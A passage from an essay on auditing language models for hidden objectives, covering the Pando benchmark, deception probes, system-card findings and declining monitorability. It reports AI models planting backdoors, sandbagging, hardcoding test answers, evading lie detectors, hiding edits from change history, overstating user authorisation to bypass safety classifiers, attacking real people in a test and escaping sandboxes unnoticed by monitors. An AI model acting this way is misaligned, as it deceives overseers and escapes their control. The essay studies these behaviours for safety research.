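Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, argue that many of these comparisons have a confounder. Suppose a model would reveal its secret if someone asked well. An auditor who asks badly but has a white-box tool may then appear to show that the tool was necessary, when better questions would have done the same job. They call this the elicitation confounder and designed their benchmark, Pando, to control for it:

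1. Choose a yes-or-no decision that depends on ten labelled fields, such as whether to buy a car given its brand, colour, price and so on. In another scenario the model judges whether a request breaks a policy, and the fields include the level of oversight and whether logging is on.
2. Draw a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. For example, the answer might be yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70.
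3. Fine-tune a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, on 100,000 examples. Keep it only if it follows the tree in more than 95% of new cases.
4. Control what the model says about its reasons. Some models learn to give the true rule, some learn to give a false one that shares no fields with it, and some get no training in explanation.
5. Show an auditor the model's answers in ten randomly chosen cases, along with the output of at most one tool on the same ten cases.
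6. Have the auditor, GPT-5.1, write down the rule it infers. A second model applies that rule to the other 90 cases, and the score is how often it matches the real model's answers.

With 20 models for each combination of tree size, scenario and type of explanation, this came to 720 models.

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Let *D* be the ten answered cases, *V* what the model says about its reasons, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's answer to it. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

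$$0\le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

where *I* is the information, in nats, that the tool's output carries about the answer beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* already give. The best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so a tool can raise its accuracy only by shifting its estimate of how likely each answer is. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the size of that shift by the amount of information. To add 5 percentage points, the tool must supply at least 0.005 nats. If the model has already stated its whole rule truthfully, there is nothing left to supply and no tool can help.

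The limit applies to an ideal predictor, but a real auditor may benefit from a tool that only restates known information more clearly, or may fail to use new information.

These are the average percentages of new cases that the auditors predicted correctly:

| What the auditor had besides the ten cases | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
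| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Search through possible trees (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model for its reasons helped the auditor more than any white-box method when the model answered truthfully. When it had learned to give false reasons, the auditor did worse after asking than with the ten cases alone. Relevance patching, which modifies how gradients are calculated, performed almost equally well whatever the model said. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing added almost nothing in any condition, and the auditor sometimes did slightly worse with them.

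The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The pattern across the three conditions is more convincing than any single difference.

The baseline in the last row of the table deserves more attention than it gets in *Pando*. It does not look inside the model. It generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten cases and takes a majority vote. When the model's explanations were false, it scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching, although it was about three points behind in the other two conditions. Its advantage was that it considered only decision trees, and the rule was a decision tree. Günther and colleagues proved a similar result about SHAP, whose scores are much more informative to a recipient who already knows that the model is simple. Nobody auditing a large language model for a hidden objective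 has that kind of knowledge.

With only three cases, relevance patching was about ten points ahead of using the cases alone when the model gave false reasons or had no training in explanation, and the gap narrowed as the number of cases grew. Pando's auditors also could not choose their cases, whereas an auditor who could would change one field at a time. Pando is therefore a poor guide to audits in which queries are easy to run and the important factors are known, but a better guide to rare misbehaviour, where an auditor may have thousands of transcripts but only a few that show the problem.

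### What the useful signal contained

To find out why the tools differed so much, Zhong and colleagues looked at the importance scores each tool gave to five of the fields in 80 car-buying models. They measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field it was, how much more depended on the field's value, and how much more depended on whether the model's rule used the field, which is the only part that helps an auditor.

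| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens might give "brand" a high score in every model, including those that don't use the brand, because they all represent the word. A probe can likewise detect information that a model never uses. The auditor needs to know whether the model uses the brand, and gradients come much closer to showing that.

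The auditors' written rules fit this account. Without explanation training, auditors with relevance patching named the right fields far more accurately, scoring 78.4% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, against 61.6% for auditors with the ten cases alone. But this did not always help them predict the model. When the rule used four fields, auditors predicted only 57% to 61% of new cases correctly, whichever method they used, even though those with relevance patching were still 22.7 points better at naming the fields. A four-field tree makes up to 15 splits, and a list of important fields does not show where they are or how they combine.

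Scores for input fields are feature attributions, in the same form as SHAP's. Plain gradients, like integrated gradients, need white-box access but describe only how the model responds to its inputs. Relevance patching is more like DeepLIFT and can in principle give different scores to two networks that behave identically. Neither method describes the steps by which the model reaches its answer. In the experiment that isolates the value of internal access most carefully, then, the benefit came from better feature attributions, and the methods designed to uncover mechanisms contributed almost nothing.

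This does not show that SHAP would have done as well. *Pando* does not list SHAP among its methods, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP often did little better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to a change in one feature. The planted rules also suited attribution unusually well. Each rule combined labelled fields, so identifying the fields revealed a large part of the rule. A model that aims for high scores from its reward model has no labelled field for what earns those scores.

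Zhong and colleagues argue that a simple test makes the failures more worrying, because a tool that cannot find a three-field rule in a small model is unlikely to find a subtle objective in a large one. That is reasonable, but the useful part of the circuit-tracing output may have been lost or buried, because there was so much output that they had to filter it and cut it to about 200,000 tokens before GPT-5.1 could read it. They also had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. The agent gained a point or two by combining gradient methods with better prompts, but found no new source of information.

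### How the flaw got there

All these experiments depend on model organisms, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how easily white-box tools found the same flaw when it was planted in several ways. The flaws were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The models were small, with about a billion parameters. For each flaw, the researchers adjusted the training so that all versions of the model showed it about equally often.

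The usual way to plant a flaw is to train a finished model further on examples of it. Activation oracles named the flaw in models trained this way 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers also made "distilled" models by training a fresh model on the outputs of a flawed one. These showed the flaw just as often, but the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers worked the flaw into the data for one stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise.

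Mixing unrelated data into the training, the remedy Cywiński and colleagues had used, did not reliably make flaws harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. So nobody has a dependable way to build a realistic test. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that measures of how realistic a model organism is correlate with how easily auditors can examine it, but does not establish that realism is the cause.

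Szablewski and colleagues got their best results when the tool could compare the flawed model with a version saved before the flaw was planted. Auditors of real models often have no such clean version.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easy to see because narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the conversation. To find the secret word in a model like the one that says everything except "gold", an auditor can look at which concepts are active just as the model starts to answer and pick out any that the conversation never mentioned. The naturally occurring mistakes in their study were caused by things already in the prompt, such as a misleading variable name, so no unrelated concept stood out.

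A hidden objective that arose in ordinary training could resemble either kind. It might be active in conversations that never mention it, as a planted secret is. If so, this sort of search could work. Or it might consist of many small tendencies that respond to ordinary features of a prompt, in which case an auditor would see nothing unusual.

### Newer tools and auditors

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a white-box tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. According to Anthropic, one copy of its model Claude writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

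According to the website AI Beat (2026), auditors with this tool found a planted motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability methods. Even with the tool, auditors missed the motivation in about six of every seven attempts.

A description can help with reconstruction without being true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the tool could reveal knowledge that a model had not expressed, show whether a hint had misled the model, and detect when the model had invented something without saying so. Results on all the tests improved early in the tool's training, but results on some auditing tests worsened with longer training. Evidently, training for accurate reconstruction stops serving an auditor's needs at some point. Bazzani and Mossing also developed extensions that reduce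 the number of false claims in the descriptions.

Supporters of such tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which an auditor then checks by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the tool had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its training data but not the replies. Claude Opus could guess each of the four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are weak evidence, but a tool for generating hypotheses should at least produce some that a well-informed outsider would miss.

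AI auditors have become very good at testing small prediction models from outside. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump at a particular age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models and run calculations, tested each copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

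Access to the weights hardly helped. On the two unflawed neural networks, GPT-6 Astra wrote a simplified formula that explained 95.1% of the variation in the network's predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it did not. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that language models with a calculation tool audited simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights equally well whether or not they could see the weights.

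These models take 25 inputs and produce one number, so they are much more like a credit-scoring model than a chatbot. A supervisor could reasonably expect good results from black-box testing on such models, though perhaps not from SHAP. Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws without a language model, but they knew which three types of flaw to look for. GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the same types. The flaws were also large. The subgroup flaw, for example, divided the predicted odds of a bad outcome by about 2.7 for between 6% and 13% of patients. None of the flaws depended on a rare trigger or disappeared when the model detected that it was being tested.

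Liu and Yang also included clean models (ones with no planted flaw), which many auditing games lack. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on these clean models. Across all the models, 60% of its checkable reports failed a check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance, though most of the failed reports described something real but small. A program could filter out the failed reports by querying the model again. When there was a planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra almost always listed it first.

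Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so its success rates do not show how often the same auditor, with its ten guesses, would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. In the sandbagging game, harmless quirks set off false alarms in several detection methods. A bank that wanted assurance that its chatbot had no hidden objective would need to know both how often an auditor misses a real one and how often it reports one that isn't there.

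## Detecting deception from internal activations, in tests and in released models

A deception probe uses a model's internal activations to give each answer a score for dishonesty, so researchers can count both the deceptive answers it misses and the honest ones it flags. An auditing game takes many rounds of questioning, but a probe adds only a small calculation to the work the model already does, so a company could run one on every answer its chatbot gives.

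### How researchers train and score a probe

The technique is older than the worry about deceptive AI. Barez and colleagues describe studies from around 2015 onwards that tested whether a layer's activations revealed, for example, the length of a sentence or its grammatical structure. To make a deception probe, researchers:

1. Collect texts in which the model is dishonest, and similar ones in which it is honest.
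2. Run the model on each text and record the activations *h* at one layer, token by token.
3. Find weights *w* and a constant *b* that push the score below towards 1 for the dishonest texts and towards 0 for the honest ones.
4. Score each token of a new answer and take the average.
5. Raise an alarm if the average is above a chosen threshold.

$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of deceptive answers that the probe catches, but also raises the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

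A very good AUROC can still go with a nearly useless alarm, because deception may be rare. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a million answers and one in 10,000 is deceptive. A probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 95 of the 100 deceptive answers, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only about 1% of its alarms are true. If *π* is the share of answers that are deceptive, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

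$$\text{share of alarms that are true}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The bank would need a far lower false-alarm rate before most alarms were worth believing:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million answers | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

The table's assumption that recall stays at 95% favours the detector, because a stricter threshold normally misses more deceptive answers. Confirming a false-alarm rate below one in 10,000 also takes about 30,000 honest answers with no false alarms, by the same arithmetic as for rare triggers, and researchers have to be sure that all 30,000 are honest.

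A bank could instead give every flagged answer a second check. If that check had the same error rates as the probe, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for a person to read. But both checks may well wrongly flag the same answers, such as honest explanations of how fraud works, and then the second check would remove far fewer false alarms.

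### Planted triggers, instructed lies and role-play

Anthropic researchers reported an early success in April 2024, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They tested models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024. To build the probe, the researchers took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired it once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the resulting activations. The probe predicted when the models would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, even though its training data contained neither the triggers nor the bad behaviour.

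This result is striking for so little data, but now mainly of historical interest. The models had acquired their flaws through narrow extra training, and Szablewski and colleagues have since found that activation-reading tools identify a flaw much less often when a model acquires it during its original training.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, studied deception that nobody had trained into the model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one probe on simple statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, and another on short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases. In one, the model acts as a trading agent, trades on an insider tip and hides this from its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

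The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The bank example uses these error rates, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance too weak for a robust defence. A bank might also see more than 1% of honest answers flagged, because they measured that rate on chat unrelated to deception, and a bank's customers often ask about scams and hidden fees.

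Later tests were harder. *Liars' Bench* (2025) collected 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, in seven datasets that differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. Existing detectors, including ones that use activations, consistently failed on some kinds of lie. They did worst when a reader could not tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied, which is when an examiner most wants to examine its activations.

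FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, has studied what happens when developers use a lie detector in training instead of only for monitoring. Developers hope that a model marked down for every detected lie will become honest, but it may instead learn to tell lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave found both outcomes in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). Under one training method, models could end up deceptive in more than 85% of cases while evading the detector. Under another, the deception rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. A sufficiently accurate detector produced honest models under both methods.

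A follow-up from FAR.AI, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), used a programming task on which models learn, without encouragement, to cheat by writing the expected test answers into their code. Some models trained against a deception probe became honest, while others kept cheating without setting it off. The activations also drifted during training whether or not the developers penalised what the probe flagged, so a probe that worked at the start could stop working by the end even if the model had not learned to evade it. Anyone who relies on a probe therefore has to measure its accuracy again after each round of training.

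The most practical success of early 2026 was in detecting misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google put such probes into service. Probes trained on short prompts initially worked poorly on long ones, so the team had to redesign them. Combining a probe with a language model that reads the text gave good results with the least computation. Misuse is easier to label than deception, because a person who reads a request for malware can usually see what it is.

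### The missing answer key

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda focus on that difficulty in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. To score a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently call deceptive and others they can confidently call honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks them. If researchers tell a model to lie, it is following instructions and may have no aim of its own in lying. If they train it to deceive, they know that the behaviour is there, but the model's internal activations may differ from those in deception that arose without such training. If a model misleads someone unprompted, they can't be sure that it wasn't merely confused.

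An incident in July 2026 shows how hard the third kind is to label. During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people.

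A labeller who read only the reasoning might label the behaviour a sincere mistake. Someone who compared the reasoning with the direct answers might suspect that it was a convenient excuse. Either label could be wrong, and a probe trained on it would learn the error. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other providers. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sensible, and it avoids the labelling problem because evaluators don't have to decide what the model believed.

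One reply to Smith and colleagues is that developers can identify specific lies without a general theory of machine belief. A bank knows its own fees and can check whether the chatbot states them correctly in other conversations. If the chatbot gives the right fee whenever a colleague asks and the wrong one whenever a customer is about to leave, the bank has a usable example of a lie. Smith and colleagues discuss several workarounds and consider them valuable but insufficient by themselves. That seems right, because a detector built from these examples would have its 95% recall only for lies about fees. That recall is little evidence that the detector would catch a model that conceals what it is trying to achieve, and finding a mechanism still would not establish an intention.

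### Can interpretability be relied on?

Examining a model's internals could help detect deception because a skilled deceiver can give examiners whatever answers they want to see, but faking the computation behind those answers seems much harder. For this reason, Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability might be the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he publicly abandoned that view in 2025.

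Nanda objects that the argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Networks seem to store more concepts in a layer than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap, and every method for separating them leaves some error. It is also unclear whether understanding even 99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception. Nanda expects neither kind of method to become highly reliable for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough, and loosely defines "highly reliable" as having a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

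One researcher replied that understanding 99.9% of a model might be enough, because people could run the part they understood and leave out the rest, which might contain a deceptive circuit. This works in principle, but the best explanations then available accounted for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small pieces of models that researchers had tried to explain.

Another reply, which seems stronger, is that companies put far more effort into making a released model sound like a friendly assistant than into shaping its activations. Academic model organisms don't get this treatment, so simple questioning may work on them but fail on commercial models. If so, experiments in which prompting beats white-box tools understate how useful the tools are on commercial models. Nobody has measured how large this effect is, and it would shrink if developers began to train against what the tools detect.

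Nanda still recommends including interpretability in a portfolio of imperfect defences, partly because its mistakes should differ from those of behavioural methods. In the bank example, adding a second detector with independent errors raises the share of true alarms from about 1% to nearly half, while adding one that makes all the same mistakes gains nothing. Evidence that probes and text-reading monitors make independent errors would therefore matter more than another point of AUROC.

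Nanda's team had already announced in March 2025 that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised in ways absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the disguised prompts. Classifiers built on a handful of autoencoder features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the disguised prompts.

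The experiment shows that an autoencoder is a poor choice when an examiner already has a concept and labelled examples of it. People sometimes cite the result as evidence against interpretability in general, but the method that won also reads activations. Without labels, an open-ended search through an autoencoder's features may still turn up something worth checking. DeepMind's researchers found autoencoders useful for this, for example to notice flaws in a dataset. A developer about to release a model often lacks labelled examples too, and Anthropic has continued to use autoencoders.

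### Internals in pre-release checks

When AI companies release a major model, they publish the results of their safety tests in a system card. Anthropic made substantial use of the model's internals in its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved well in tests but often remarked that it seemed to be in one. The researchers looked for features whose response to test scenarios had grown stronger during training, and several of the strongest represented fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed features of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, although generally no more than earlier Claude models did.

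By changing the model's suspicion that it was being tested and watching the result, the researchers obtained causal evidence that part of its good behaviour depended on that suspicion. They did not need to label any answer as deceptive. Behaviour alone would not have shown this, because a model could write "this looks like a test" and then act well even if the suspicion made no difference.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features included ones labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to identify the features that affected the output. A companion summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated pipeline that regularly sampled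 transcripts during training and checked them for features related to deception, cheating and awareness of tests. Checks at this stage are useful because developers can still change the training.

The most memorable findings came from misbehaviour that the researchers could already see. The newsletter writer kenhuangus recounts two of the cases. In one, the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, then tried to disguise its accuracy. In the other, it edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history. Features associated with concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at those points, even when the model's written reasoning mentioned no such aim. Someone who read only the reasoning could have taken the missing entries in the change history for carelessness.

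These cases are persuasive because the actions themselves look like concealment and the activations make an innocent explanation less likely. The features alone would be weaker evidence, because a feature labelled "concealment" might also be active when a model reads about concealment or anticipates being accused of it. The incidents came from earlier versions, and *Overview*, another summary of the same card, reports that such behaviour was much rarer in the final model. It also reports that positive emotions in the model's activations reduced deliberation and made it act more impulsively, while negative ones made it more cautious, which few people would have guessed from transcripts.

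*Overview* states that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. Failure-First's analysis uses the same 29% for private awareness of breaking safety rules, and reports test awareness that only the activations revealed in 7.6% of audit turns. At least one of these readings of the 29% is wrong. The 7.6% is a share of turns rather than whole transcripts, so it can't be subtracted from the 29%.

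By the time it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic was presenting white-box checks as an established part of its procedure. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that the model's internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This matters to a developer because teaching a model a rule won't help if the model already knows the rule and breaks it anyway. But knowingly breaking a rule is not necessarily deception, since a model can do it openly.

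Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) shows that the events a deception probe would need to catch are rare in ordinary work. Monitoring inside the company found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses checked, and the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. At such rates, a probe that flags 1% of honest answers would raise far more false alarms than true ones. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models tested so far at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor,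 which makes the failure to find strategic deception slightly less reassuring.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic measured test awareness from the inside. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak, or that awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. These are the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more:

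| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

This scale improves on counting active features because it measures whether the model *used* what it represented. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual to make a good impression. It might also behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in the UK incident. The audit makes the model look safer than it is in the first case and more dangerous in the second. Without knowing which is more common, a reader can't correct for either. Suppressing the awareness, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, is one way to find out.

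Anthropic bases its conclusions on more than model internals. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in everything it does without the company knowing. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed harmful training, an analysis of how the models in question were trained, and the alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that test awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". Much as Nanda recommended, this judgement combines several kinds of imperfect evidence, none of which certifies on its own that the model is honest.

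In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described the interpretability team's current thinking in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. If so, a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another, and reassuring findings from its activations may not carry over for the same reason. A developer would have to examine the internals in many contexts, including ones that resemble real work more than a test.

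### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

Most monitoring of AI agents still relies on what they do and write. Typically, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which AISI published on 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that overseers can catch it when it does something undesirable. In the institute's tests of unreleased models, they tracked the properties that make this possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

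One such property is that hard problems force a model to write its reasoning down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes tests in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had managed problems estimated at more than about six minutes. Whatever GPT-6 Astra does to solve such a problem happens in its activations, where a monitor that reads text can't follow it.

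Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test measured this ability under explicit instructions, so it provides no evidence of how often models withhold reasoning without being told to.

In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model code-named DERWENT. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in at most about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with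 its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

The figure that attracted most attention came from a pre-release test in which Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor.

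The 96% is how often the model considered the possibility at all in one of UK AISI's tests, while the 43% is how often awareness shaped a choice in Anthropic's own audits. Both figures can be right, because a model could consider the possibility almost every time and usually carry on as before.

The 96% figure would also be much more informative if we knew how often the model has the same thought during real work. If it wondered about tests in 96% of ordinary tasks too, the thought would not help it tell tests from real work, and it could not use the thought to behave well only when tested. If the rate in ordinary work were 5%, the tests would be easy to recognise and their results would deserve much less trust. An examiner could estimate the rate in ordinary work from a developer's records, using a probe for test awareness or searching the model's reasoning.

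Developers' own reports agree with the institute's. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind accepts that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity. Their reasoning remained transparent when they did so, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully altered it. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

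This changes the balance of Nanda's portfolio. In 2025 Nanda thought that reading a model's chain of thought was an easier win than interpretability, which was a fair assessment of that year's models. As models do more without writing it down, more of the evidence shifts from the text to the activations. That strengthens the case for white-box tools but does not improve the tools themselves. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to include "other available evidence" besides actions and outputs, which would surely cover activations. But the monitor in the sandbox result saw only actions, so the result does not show whether a probe would have caught the escapes.

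### Reading a released model without an answer key

There are no ground-truth labels showing when a released model is being deceptive, so nobody knows the recall or false-alarm rate of a white-box check on it. How much this matters depends on whether the check found signs of deception.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and uses a check that wrongly reports one in 10% of clean models. The check finds nothing. If it detects real hidden objectives 90% of the time, the evaluator's estimate should fall from 5% to about 0.6%. If it detects them only 15% of the time, about the best rate reported for auditors who used Anthropic's natural-language descriptions of activations on a planted motivation, the estimate should fall only to 4.7%. How much a clean result should reassure the evaluator therefore depends on the detection rate, which has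 to be measured on model organisms whose planted flaws may not resemble natural ones.

A positive finding can be more useful because an evaluator can follow it up. If activations suggest that a model hid an edit, the evaluator can look for the edit. If they suggest that the model behaves well because it suspects a test, researchers can suppress the suspicion and run the test again. The result doesn't depend on the probe's accuracy, since any change in behaviour is visible from outside. Researchers should also suppress unrelated features to check that the disruption itself didn't cause the change.

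One response to Nanda was that safety may not require finding every deceptive circuit, only knowing whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. The increase from 32% to 43% in choices shaped by test awareness is the kind of evidence this approach would need. But a better autoencoder, a more capable AI judge or more realistic audit scenarios could each change the figure even if the models stayed the same. A developer could reduce this doubt by running the same tools and scenarios on an old model each time it tests a new one, and publishing both results.

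## Whether explanation duties crowd out the inspection of internals

Explanation duties crowd out the inspection of internals only if there would be more inspection without them. If a bank produces thousands of SHAP reports but never examines its chatbot's activations, the reports may not be the cause, because the bank may have no access to the activations.

The evidence so far is mostly indirect. A better test would compare similar firms under different rules, which may soon be possible in North America. In 2026 the OCC withdrew a handbook that had told US examiners to judge whether some bank models were explainable enough. In Canada, OSFI's guideline will make explainability an explicit expectation from May 2027. If such duties crowd out the inspection of internals, US banks should gradually come to do more of this inspection than Canadian banks. But the comparison might well show no difference,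 because banks in both countries probably do almost no inspection of this kind.

### How the duties could do harm

Compliance work might take people and money that would otherwise go into studying models' internals. This seems unlikely at banks, because many of them use vendors' models whose internals they cannot inspect, and that would not change if supervisors stopped mentioning SHAP.

Funding for mechanistic interpretability also comes largely from elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay hostile to the field, argues that the attention it gets depends too much on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Neither group bases its budget on insurance supervisors' recommendations. Explanation duties could more plausibly draw away researchers than money, since a young scientist can rarely work on both better attribution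 scores and circuits. Testing that would require data on grants and hiring.

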